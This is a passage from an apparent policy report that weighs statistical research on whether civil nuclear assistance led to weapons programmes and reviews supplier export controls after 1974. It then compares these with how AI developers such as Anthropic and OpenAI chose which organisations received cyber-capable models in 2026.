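His data contain 5,418 country-years without a power reactor operating or under construction, and 780 with one. Countries started a weapons programme in 0.20 per cent of the years without a reactor and 0.51 per cent of the years with one, a rate about two and a half times as high. That is about 11 starts without a reactor and 4 with one. At the lower rate, the 780 country-years would have produced between one and two starts, so the apparent effect of nuclear energy, before controlling for other factors, is two or three extra weapons programmes in almost half a century.

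At these yearly rates, among countries that begin without a weapons programme, about ten in 100 with a reactor would start one over twenty years, compared with four in 100 without a reactor. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller estimates that a nuclear energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, which is too small for him to distinguish from chance. If that estimate is right, five or six countries in 100 would start one instead of four.

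The same calculation works for sensitive help, where an increase of 711 per cent multiplies the risk by about eight. Six countries acquired the bomb by 2000 without appearing on Kroenig's list of recipients, an annual risk of roughly 0.1 per cent. Eight times that is 0.8 per cent. Over twenty years, a country's chance of acquiring the bomb would be about 2 per cent without sensitive help and about 15 per cent with it, so roughly 85 in every 100 recipients would still not have one.

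The actual record is a little worse than that. Of Kroenig's twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Algeria and Libya never acquired it, and Iran had no known weapon by mid-2025. Most sensitive help therefore did not lead to a bomb, but four nuclear arsenals among twelve recipients would hardly reassure a supplier. Even a small absolute risk may be too high when the outcome is this serious.

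### Which came first, the help or the ambition?

Countries that received help differed from the rest before any help arrived. In Kroenig's data, countries that had received sensitive help were in a long-running rivalry with another state in 76 per cent of the years observed, compared with 27 per cent for the others. They met his threshold for industrial capacity (producing steel and having more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity) in about 75 per cent of years, compared with 23 per cent. Threatened, industrial countries are more likely to build a bomb with or without help, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of threat and industry to the help.

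Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies, which adds to this selection effect. Governments that ask for help because they already want a weapon add to it too.

Kroenig tried to correct for the differences by matching. For each country-year with sensitive help, he picked the most similar one without it, then compared only the matched years. Matching removed most of the imbalance, leaving 77 per cent of the recipients' years and 74 per cent of the others' in a rivalry. The estimated effect grew, with recipients now about thirteen times as likely as the others to acquire a bomb in a given year.

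Matching can balance countries only on recorded variables, and no dataset records how much a government privately wants a bomb. Suppliers sometimes knew that a recipient wanted one. France gave Israel a weapon design and China gave one to Pakistan, and such a design has no civil use. In these cases, the help is partly a sign that the recipient was already trying to build a weapon.

Kroenig's analysis of the 18 countries that had a weapons programme is better evidence on this point, because all of them wanted a bomb to some degree. Among these countries, sensitive help was associated with about four times the risk of acquiring one, roughly half the ratio in the full sample. Ambition probably explains some of the original effect, but a sizeable part remained. Still, some of these governments badly wanted a bomb while others were half-hearted, and suppliers may have preferred to help the determined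 ones.

The order of events is easier to check for power reactors. On Miller's list of 17 countries that sought weapons after 1954, ten had a power reactor operating or under construction at some point during the effort. Five of them, France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, began building their first power reactor after starting their weapons programmes. The other five, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, had begun building one before, but only Argentina had one running when its weapons programme started. Iran had by then stopped work on its power station because of the war with Iraq.

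To reduce this problem, Miller compared the presence of a reactor in one year with the start of a weapons programme in the next. The one-year gap establishes the order of recorded events, but it cannot account for intentions a government may already have had. India's Homi Bhabha, for example, was asking about the effects of nuclear explosions before Canada had agreed to supply a reactor.

Selection can also make help look safer than it is. If suppliers refuse reactors to governments they suspect, the countries with reactors will be the less dangerous ones. The United States has tried to do this, but Miller knows of only one case, Libya, where outside pressure stopped a suspected country from beginning a power reactor. Libya had already started a weapons programme by then. Countries with nuclear energy programmes are also more likely to have an ally with nuclear weapons, which gives them less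 need for their own, but Miller controls for such alliances.

The same doubt applies to Kroenig's negative result for reactors. Countries that accept a reactor under safeguards may be the ones least interested in a bomb, so the result doesn't show that reactors make a country safer. The doubt also applies to Kroenig's finding that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire a bomb.

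Adding controls can also hide part of the effect being studied. Suppose a country's power programme leads it to import a reprocessing plant, and it then makes a bomb from the plutonium. A model that compares only countries with the same reprocessing plants would miss part of the power programme's effect. For this reason Miller left cooperation agreements, sensitive nuclear assistance, home-grown nuclear capacity and treaty membership out of his main models. These were the models most likely to show that power stations lead to bombs, and he still found no clear effect. When he added treaty membership and measures of nuclear capacity as a check, the result hardly changed.

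### When one or two countries decide the result

With so few cases, a researcher's judgement about a single country can change the result. Miller's comparison without controls shows a weak association between energy programmes and weapons programmes, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If he leaves out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when the country began seeking weapons, the association shrinks and could easily be due to chance.

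Kroenig's result is only slightly sturdier. It held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan individually, but was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two of them. As he points out, that left only one country that had received sensitive help and then built a bomb. His margins of error are also wide. The figures he reports imply that sensitive help could multiply the risk by as little as two or as much as 28. In the matched sample, the range is even wider, from less than double to nearly a hundredfold. The data support a large effect, but give little basis for preferring an estimate of eight times to one of three or twenty.

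North Korea is hard to categorise. It kept its reactors secret for years, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. An international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 but stopped the next year. Miller therefore counts North Korea as having sought the bomb without an energy programme. By his count, four of the nine countries with an energy programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight without one. If North Korea is moved to the group with a programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and 29 per cent without, which looks like a real advantage.

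Miller then repeated the comparison using a different list of weapons programmes, compiled by the political scientist Philipp Bleek. With North Korea in its original group, countries with an energy programme did worse than the others, at 50 per cent against 60. With North Korea moved to the other group, they did slightly better, at 55 per cent against 50. With only about 17 countries, none of these gaps is convincing.

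Lists of who sought weapons also change as historians learn more. The dataset Miller used counts Australia, Egypt and Syria among the countries that sought a bomb, but an earlier version of it did not. It is also hard to decide what counts as help. An American firm helped design the plant where India separated its plutonium, yet Kroenig does not count India as a recipient. Including it would add another country to his list that received help and then built a bomb. He also leaves out South Africa, which had German help with its nuclear programme. His yes-or-no measure treats Egypt, which got some French help with reprocessing in 1980, the same as Israel, which got a plutonium plant and a weapon design.

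Another reason to be cautious about any one finding is that, according to Miller, quantitative researchers have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine cases of countries acquiring the bomb are too few to separate thirty causes reliably, so some of these predictors must be coincidences in the data.

Miller's finding of no effect has the opposite weakness, because his sample is so small that a real effect might not show up. He accepts that his tests have limited power, but replies that an effect hidden by a shortage of data should still produce a large positive estimate with a wide margin of error, and seven of his nine models gave negative estimates. The reply is fair but less persuasive for reactors in operation. Only one country in the data started a weapons programme while it had a working power reactor, compared with an expected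 number between one and two based on the rate for other countries. One more case would have reversed the comparison.

### Why power stations might add little risk

Miller argues that power reactors make a bomb easier to build but harder to get away with, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment abroad, employs known scientists and usually has inspectors on its sites, which gives foreign intelligence agencies something to watch. It also depends on imported fuel, so sanctions can do it more harm.

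To test the first part, Miller used 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking a bomb. American analysts underestimated the progress of a weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with an energy programme, and in 52 per cent of the others. But they were hardly more accurate about countries with an energy programme, because they overestimated progress in 48 per cent of those assessments, against 15 per cent of the rest. About a third of the assessments in each group were right.

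An energy programme seems to have made American analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. Suspicion may be enough to discourage a government if it leads to pressure, and the United States imposed sanctions more than three times as often on countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme as on those that sought them without one. But the declassified assessments are not a random sample, and Miller warns that officials may have released fewer of the ones that missed a weapons programme.

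His explanation implies that the result depends on what suppliers do. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his summary of the research for policymakers, warns that the political obstacles come largely from deliberate policy and could weaken as the United States loses its share of the reactor market. If so, a country that buys a power station today from a less strict supplier may not behave as buyers have since 1954.

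### Where the association is clearest

Sensitive nuclear help has the strongest statistical link to acquiring the bomb. The link holds after matching and among countries that were already trying to build one. The main doubt is how much of the effect comes from the help and how much from the determination of the governments that sought it.

Help did the most harm where the recipient had the ability and a reason to use it. In Kroenig's main model, the risk of acquiring a bomb was about thirty times as high for a country above the industrial threshold as for one below it. Sensitive help made a much smaller difference. A long-running rivalry also raised the risk, and a defence pact with a nuclear-armed ally lowered it, though both results were only marginally significant. Libya received enrichment equipment and a weapon design from Pakistan, but had no bomb when it gave up its programme in the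 early 2000s. Israel, which had hostile neighbours and capable scientists, had a bomb within about a decade of the first French help.

Findings on the risk of ordinary civil help depend on what researchers count. Fuhrmann uses a broad measure of agreements and finds a higher risk, most of all for threatened countries. Kroenig measures reactor help and finds a lower risk, while Miller measures power stations and finds no clear effect. Suppliers have most reason to worry about threatened countries, because the histories of India and Pakistan agree with Fuhrmann's result. None of these studies gives strong grounds for thinking that a research reactor or a training course led to a bomb in a country with no serious enemy.

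These studies may all miss another effect, the spread of the ability to make weapons material, because they count only weapons and weapons programmes. According to data that Miller cites, 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of these had nuclear energy programmes. Miller replies that such countries cannot start a nuclear war. Still, a study that counts only bombs treats Japan, which has tons of separated plutonium, the same as Norway.

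## What changed when suppliers tightened the rules

For most of the first twenty years of Atoms for Peace, suppliers inspected only what they had supplied. After India's test in 1974, they refused some exports, pressed customers to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and later tried to get bomb-usable fuel back. Comparing the years before and after 1974 gives only a rough idea of how much control a supplier can regain once sharing has begun, because oil prices, the reactor market and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed at about the same time.

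### What the first inspectors could see

The early American agreements gave the United States the right to examine a plant's design, ask for reports and send inspectors. The operator kept accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors checked those accounts against what they found. The IAEA took over this work in the 1960s (IAEA, 1983). Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway, and its rules did not cover reprocessing and fuel plants until 1966 to 1968.

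These safeguards covered only supplied items and the bomb material that came from them, so a country could run an inspected foreign reactor alongside a home-built plant that inspectors could not enter. *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a chapter of a 1977 study for Congress, gives the Indian plants behind the 1974 test as an example. At the end of 1982, the IAEA knew of four countries without recognised weapons status that had both inspected and uninspected plants: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Inspectors also could not follow trained staff from an inspected plant to an uninspected one.

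The wording of the promises was another weakness. Under the older agreements, a country promised not to use the inspected items to further "any military purpose", in the words of a later IAEA comparison, so India could say that its explosion was not military. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap by banning all nuclear explosives, but it opened a smaller one by letting members withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

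### New rules after 1974

In the months after India's test, American officials sounded out the Soviet Union, France, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan about common export rules. Declassified papers collected in Burr (2017), *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, show that France was reluctant at first. The countries met in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No agreed standard governed the export of sensitive nuclear plants until they settled their first rules in autumn 1975, so France had broken none when it negotiated to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

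The Nuclear Suppliers Group's voluntary guidelines asked members to require safeguards on exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. For years, each supplier could still decide whether to demand full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Canada began withholding uranium from countries without full-scope safeguards in 1977. The group made them a condition of supply only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

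The United States acted alone in 1978, when Congress passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act*. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries without recognised weapons status. New agreements also had to give Washington a veto over the enrichment or reprocessing of American material, and a right to demand material and equipment back if the partner exploded a nuclear device or ended its IAEA safeguards. The President could waive these requirements.

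Congress also told the President to renegotiate existing agreements. Australia and Canada, which had strict rules of their own, agreed to new terms, but many others refused. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), foreign governments complained that the United States was imposing conditions retroactively, and officials had not expected such stubborn opposition. Congress had promised a reliable supply of fuel to make the terms easier to accept, but GAO found that the promises either meant little to other countries or had not been fulfilled. An American offer to store foreign used fuel, which would have given customers less reason to reprocess, had led to nothing after three years.

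GAO judged that the Act had a limited early effect. Twelve more countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1978, and interest in enrichment and reprocessing had declined, but GAO could not tell how much American policy had contributed to either change.

### The dispute over Tarapur

India's power station at Tarapur was the hardest test of the new law. ThePrint recounts that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the station's fuel for 30 years. India allowed inspections at Tarapur but refused them at the plants it had built itself. The 1978 Act therefore required Washington to stop the promised deliveries unless India accepted those inspections within a grace period.

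President Jimmy Carter tried to use the grace period to persuade India. In April 1978 he approved a shipment by executive order, arguing that a refusal would make a settlement less likely (Carter, 1978). India did not change its position. The historian Jayita Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, concludes that Carter's diplomacy with India was a public relations success but achieved little of substance.

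By 1980 the argument had become a legal one. The Act exempted an export if the application had arrived before September 1979 and the first shipment was reasonably planned to take place before March 1980. The State Department argued that two Indian applications qualified, but according to papers of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the department offered only one sentence of assertion and no analysis. The commissioners voted 5–0 against the shipment, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980).

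Carter overruled them, arguing that withholding the fuel would leave non-proliferation "set back, not advanced". Congress could block the 38-ton shipment only if both chambers objected. The House rejected it by 298 votes to 98, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46.

The case for sending the fuel was stronger than it looks, because stopping deliveries would have put the existing inspections at risk in the hope of gaining wider ones. India said that a refusal would break the 1963 agreement, and it could then have claimed to be free of its own promises, including those about the used fuel already at Tarapur. The case against was that every exception encouraged other customers to wait for their own. Pakistani officials resented American pressure on their programme while India, which had exploded a nuclear device, still received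 uranium.

In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with Tarapur still under inspection. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, though the law requiring them stayed in force after the contract ended. In 2008, thirty years after the law was passed, the United States exempted India from the requirement, once the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to allow the trade.

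### Converting reactors and recovering fuel

The United States had more success with highly enriched uranium in research reactors, because it could offer operators a substitute. Designers like this fuel because it packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, which gives a strong supply of neutrons. To get the same result below 20 per cent enrichment, engineers had to develop denser fuel with more uranium in each plate. The work of converting reactors began in 1978 and had reached its 111th conversion, at Kyoto University, by December 2025, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency in charge of the work.

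Medical isotopes were a separate problem because producers made molybdenum-99 from highly enriched uranium. The major producers have all switched away from it. According to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), the industry used 40 to 50 kilograms a year at the turn of the century and now uses none.

Recovering the old fuel has been harder, partly because nobody had kept track of it. When Congress asked in 1992 where the exported uranium was, American agencies estimated that 17,500 kilograms remained abroad but could verify the location of only 1,160, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011). American agreements did not require partners to report regularly on the material's location, and American officials had no right to check how well it was guarded without the partner's permission. American teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that security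 met international guidelines about half the time.

A later search by the regulator's staff was more successful. They went through nearly 1,700 export records and reported in 2014 that the United States had sent about 22,600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to 35 countries as reactor fuel and material for making isotopes. About 7,700 kilograms, a third of the total, had come back (Horn and Emche, 2015, *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*). Twenty countries still held some. Breaking Energy notes that the staff could not reconcile the records for about 1,600 kilograms. That is enough for about sixty bombs at 25 kilograms each, though missing paperwork and measurement errors can explain such a gap without any theft.

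Much of the rest will stay where it is. In 2011 the officials running the recovery programme told GAO that 12,400 kilograms were not eligible for return. More than 10,000 of these were in Germany, France and Japan, in types of fuel that the United States could not dispose of. The officials considered this material well protected and gave priority to smaller amounts in less secure places. That makes sense if the main fear is theft, but it makes weight a poor measure of success.

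Since 1996 the NNSA has removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, including material from other suppliers. In its most recent recovery, in spring 2026, a team took 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a reactor in Venezuela whose research had ended in 1991, according to NNSA (2026). The removal took less than six weeks after the team visited the site, but the fuel had been surplus for 35 years. NTI counts 25 countries that have given up all their weapons-usable material over the past two decades and 24 that still have some.

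### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, after Washington decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. In late 1974 aides warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had told journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. South Korea was also negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant. The South Korean ambassador protested that the plant was too small for weapons, until an American official pointed out that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs. Burr records that the ambassador conceded this was "devastating".

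The United States could threaten South Korea's electricity supply. The country was buying its second American power reactor, Kori-2, with an American government loan. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials proposed warning Seoul that the French plant would cost it $249 million in credits. The threat was credible because members of Congress had already postponed hearings on the loan, according to a State Department cable in the same archive. Officials also offered South Korea a share in a future regional reprocessing plant.

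Other suppliers helped. Canada made its own reactor sale conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Korea joined in April 1975. A French official remarked that there was little money in reprocessing plants, and that France would not object to a cancellation if the French company recovered its costs. Without this cooperation, South Korea could have played one supplier off against another.

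Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Pressure stopped the plant but did not fully end South Korea's interest in the technology. The country admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, lists South Korea with Iran, Brazil and Pakistan as countries that Washington failed to talk out of making nuclear fuel. That seems too harsh for the 1970s, when the United States got what it asked for.

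Taiwan was even more dependent. American companies had supplied all six of its power reactors, and it relied on the United States for protection against China. Under American pressure, Taiwan's government promised in 1976 not to reprocess. Work continued quietly until 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who was informing for the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then had Taiwan shut down the Canadian-supplied research reactor that could have provided the plutonium.

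Miller argues in his summary for the Belfer Center that the threat to their nuclear energy programmes is an important reason why South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Sweden have no bomb. In South Korea and Taiwan, this threat is hard to separate from the threat to withdraw military protection, because the United States supplied both the fuel and the protection. South Korea's Park wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection, so withdrawing the troops would have given him more reason to build one, while cutting off a loan carried no such risk.

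### Where the same pressure failed

India could run most of its programme without foreign help, and it was not an American ally. A fuel cut-off threatened one power station.

Pakistan depended on the United States for aid but not for nuclear supplies, and by 1981 it had no nuclear cooperation agreement that Washington could cancel. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was importing enrichment equipment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help and offered to resume the aid. Pakistan could reasonably conclude that the pressure would not last, and it cared more about matching India than about the aid.

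Brazil and Argentina had other suppliers. In 1974 the United States announced that it could promise new customers enriched uranium only if it had capacity to spare, and it would not export enrichment technology. Brazil turned to West Germany, which in 1975 agreed to provide reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Argentina chose reactors that run on natural uranium, partly to avoid needing anyone's enriched fuel, and bought a heavy water plant from Switzerland.

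Pressure therefore worked where the customer relied on the United States for both electricity and defence and other suppliers backed the American position. South Korea and Taiwan met both conditions, but they are only two cases, and both governments also had strong economic reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

### What a supplier could take back

Suppliers could most easily withhold what they had not yet delivered, such as replacement fuel and spare parts for reactors. When India was urgently seeking components for Tarapur, nine U.S. senators responded with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which noted that India had still not joined the treaty. This control weakens as a customer finds other sources, and each time a supplier uses it, customers have more reason to look for them.

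The United States had a contractual right to demand the return of material it had already delivered, but it would have had no practical way to seize a reactor core from an unwilling government. The fuel it did recover came mostly from friendly countries that were glad to be rid of it.

Nobody could take back knowledge that was already out, including what the leading nuclear countries had released at Geneva in 1955. By 1983 the IAEA thought 20 to 25 countries were technically capable of reprocessing. Governments had kept enrichment secret at Geneva, but ten or more countries had acquired that technology too, so secrecy had delayed its spread without keeping it under control.

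A partner that loses access to an AI model likewise keeps the exploits it has already obtained. But those exploits stop working once everyone has installed the patch, whereas a chemical process for separating plutonium works as well now as it did in 1955.

### Did tighter rules send buyers elsewhere?

American companies certainly lost ground. GAO's figures for reactors exported outside the communist countries show how much:

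| Years | Capacity exported by all suppliers (megawatts) | American share |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 24,900 | 86% |
| 1974–77 | 34,400 | 45% |
| 1978–80 | 9,800 | 39% |

Most of the fall in the American share came before the 1978 Act, and some came before India's test, since the share was already down to 60 per cent in 1973. French and West German firms were growing, and the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974. Customers had good reason to want a second supplier even before Washington added political conditions.

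American suppliers lost some sales because of the conditions. Iran would not accept an American veto over reprocessing and ordered six reactors from West Germany and France. An American company lost a contract to supply components to Argentina, worth an estimated $60 million, because Argentina would not accept full-scope safeguards. Spain, however, bought West German reactors because the financing was better. South Korea ordered four more American reactors after the Act passed, with a clause letting it cancel if export licences came late. GAO could not quantify the Act's own effect.

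Losing a sale to a rival supplier harms non-proliferation only if the rival imposes weaker conditions, as West Germany did in its deal with Brazil. France, by contrast, had said by 1981 that it would stop exporting reprocessing technology. GAO also saw an advantage in Europe's new enrichment plants, because a country with several possible suppliers would find it harder to justify building its own plant. Miller, who worries about America's shrinking market share, advises Washington not to insist that every partner permanently give up enrichment and reprocessing (the "gold standard"), because buyers can go to suppliers such as Russia that do not require it.

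The other half of the claim is that refusals drive countries into secret programmes. French officials argued this at the time, and the IAEA warned in 1983 that embargoes might spur some governments to build fuel plants outside inspection. The best example is Argentina, which began a secret enrichment plant in 1978 and, when it revealed the plant in 1983, blamed the United States for cutting off its supply of enriched uranium. Pakistan is a weaker example because Abdul Qadeer Khan had brought the centrifuge designs home before the French reprocessing deal collapsed. The refusal made enrichment more important to Pakistan but did not start its enrichment programme.

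Despite these cases, few countries have become nuclear powers. In 1975 the CIA listed ten countries that might get the bomb next, according to Robichaud in Asterisk, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so since. Robichaud also credits alliances, sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb, and we cannot separate their effects from those of the export rules by timing alone. The new rules also could not control much of what those three countries relied on, such as South Africa's own enrichment process and Pakistan's stolen designs. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor modelled on a published British design from the 1950s.

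## How recipients of cyber-capable AI have been chosen

AI companies chose who received cyber-capable AI until the US government stepped in, about two months after Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview. The United States had shared nuclear technology for about twenty years before it seriously tightened its rules.

### A proposal for ranking defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already worked out how a company might choose recipients. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), it proposed that developers use differential access to keep defenders ahead of attackers. It thought developers focused on how people might misuse a model and rarely checked whether defenders could use it safely, and so kept useful tools from organisations that needed them.

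The institute described three approaches, which get stricter as models become more capable. Under "promote access", which suits the least dangerous models, the developer spreads a model as widely as it can and may publish it for anyone to download. Under "manage access", the developer checks who its users are and gives the trusted ones more freedom. The institute reserved "deny by default" for models that could, for example, give a criminal gang the hacking ability of a state. It wanted some defenders to benefit even from these models, so this approach gives access to a few who have been carefully vetted.

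A developer would first measure the model's hacking skill on a scale that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score in any area determines how strictly to limit it, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

The developer would then set a goal. The institute advised making it specific, because a broad goal such as reducing flaws in open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) leaves too many candidates. If the goal is instead to catch mistakes while programmers are writing the code, the obvious candidates are open-source programmers and the firms that make their tools.

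Finally, the developer would rank the candidates on criticality, meaning how much damage a break-in would cause, and maturity, meaning how well the organisation protects itself and how quickly it could put an AI model to use. Large suppliers such as Microsoft, Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike score high on both, and the institute put them in its top group. It gave the same priority to organisations that are critical but not mature, such as many power and water companies, which would need extra help. Security researchers came next, because their own systems matter less but their work protects other people's.

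At a minimum, every recipient would need reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how its staff use the model, and experience of dealing with security incidents. A developer could also check the recipient's location, owners and suppliers for ties to hostile countries. American officials in the 1950s asked much less about the people they trained in reactor engineering.

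The method favours large technology companies, with good reason. Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, so a repair to Windows protects far more people than a repair to one hospital's network. The institute accepted that strict limits could widen the gap between rich organisations and the schools, hospitals and water utilities that attackers already target. As one way round this, it suggested that a trusted operator, such as a government, could use the model to stage test attacks for other organisations, which would learn their weaknesses without getting the model.

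### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners in April 2026. On 2 June it added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

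This is close to the institute's idea of criticality. The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and the June expansion brought in more of them. Many of the new partners maintain software that governments and other organisations around the world rely on.

New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model. Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the new partners or their countries, or list the requirements, so outsiders cannot check how strictly the company applied them. Anthropic had worked with existing partners, the security industry, open-source programmers and the US government for several weeks before expanding the programme.

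Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It wanted to offer these abilities to everyone, but had not yet developed safeguards that would block attackers without also blocking defenders. In the meantime, it planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program to let many more organisations use these abilities for specific defensive tasks.

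Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its roughly 200 partners make up at most one in a thousand of these. For the rest, it offered Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches using Anthropic's publicly available models.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and takes applications. In April it added more levels of access and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests from vetted users. The model can help them work out what a malicious program does without its source code, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The company kept stricter controls on the least restricted abilities. In *Accelerating the cyber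 defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI says access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

The early members were mostly large. OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up by mid-April, all of them American. Eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others sold security, networking or computing. The list included no power companies, water companies or hospitals. The American and British government institutes that test AI models also got access, so they could evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber and its safeguards.

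OpenAI tried to reach smaller defenders with $10 million in free use of its models. The first recipients were four specialist security firms, two that protect the outside code that programs depend on and two that search for flaws. A small software team without its own security staff would benefit only through those firms' work.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that at the end of April OpenAI promised to extend the programme to government "at every level", including public health systems, emergency services and local infrastructure. OpenAI had already demonstrated its model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

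Commercial ties also played a part. OpenAI gave Microsoft, one of its largest investors, access to its most capable models for security work. In return, Microsoft had its security team help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. The deal means a partner's usefulness to the supplier can count alongside its usefulness to the public, though it does not show favouritism, since Microsoft would rank near the top under almost any criteria.

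OpenAI later grouped this work under the name Daybreak, and security vendors can apply to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI's page for Daybreak partners, some vendors run the model themselves and give customers only the results. This resembles the institute's idea of a testing service, except that a company sells the service.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
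|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic, after talks with partners, industry and the US government | OpenAI, from those who apply |
| Main criterion | An attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic | Legitimate defensive work, with more freedom for more trusted users |
| Vetting | Partners must meet security requirements first | Users must prove who they are, and the least restricted abilities carry stricter controls |
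| Monitoring and withdrawal | Partners use the model over the internet, so Anthropic can record requests, block them or end access | Users also reach the models remotely, so OpenAI has the same powers |

Anthropic's short list of recipients was easier to monitor and consisted of organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. OpenAI's approach can reach defenders whom Anthropic would never have thought to invite, but it depends on checking many applicants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had warned that such checks are difficult and that smaller organisations often have weaker security.

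### NATO and allied governments

OpenAI's programme also spread abroad, mostly to American allies. In April OpenAI briefed Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. By May it was giving European organisations access to a newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Cole (2026), in *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?*, asked whether this access would make European companies more secure or just more dependent on an American supplier.

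In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described its largest arrangement with a foreign body. OpenAI works with NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which gives the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models for protecting allied networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, including both text the models read and text they wrote. This figure indicates heavy use in the busiest month, but it doesn't measure how much safer the networks became.

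NATO members' national agencies make their own arrangements, separately from NATO's core institutions. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also given access to the European Union's cyber agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses the models to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine is not in NATO, but it shares an enemy with the alliance. Fuhrmann found that nuclear suppliers also tended to help countries that shared their enemies.

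In early November, participants in a NATO-linked exercise in Tallinn used Daybreak to build and run AI agents for "cyber operations", with an emphasis on human oversight. "Cyber operations" can include attack as well as defence. A bank's use of a model that finds flaws in its software is fairly easy to describe. A military alliance has legitimate reasons to learn both attack and defence, so a promise of defensive use is harder to define and check.

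### The June orders

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its expansion, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

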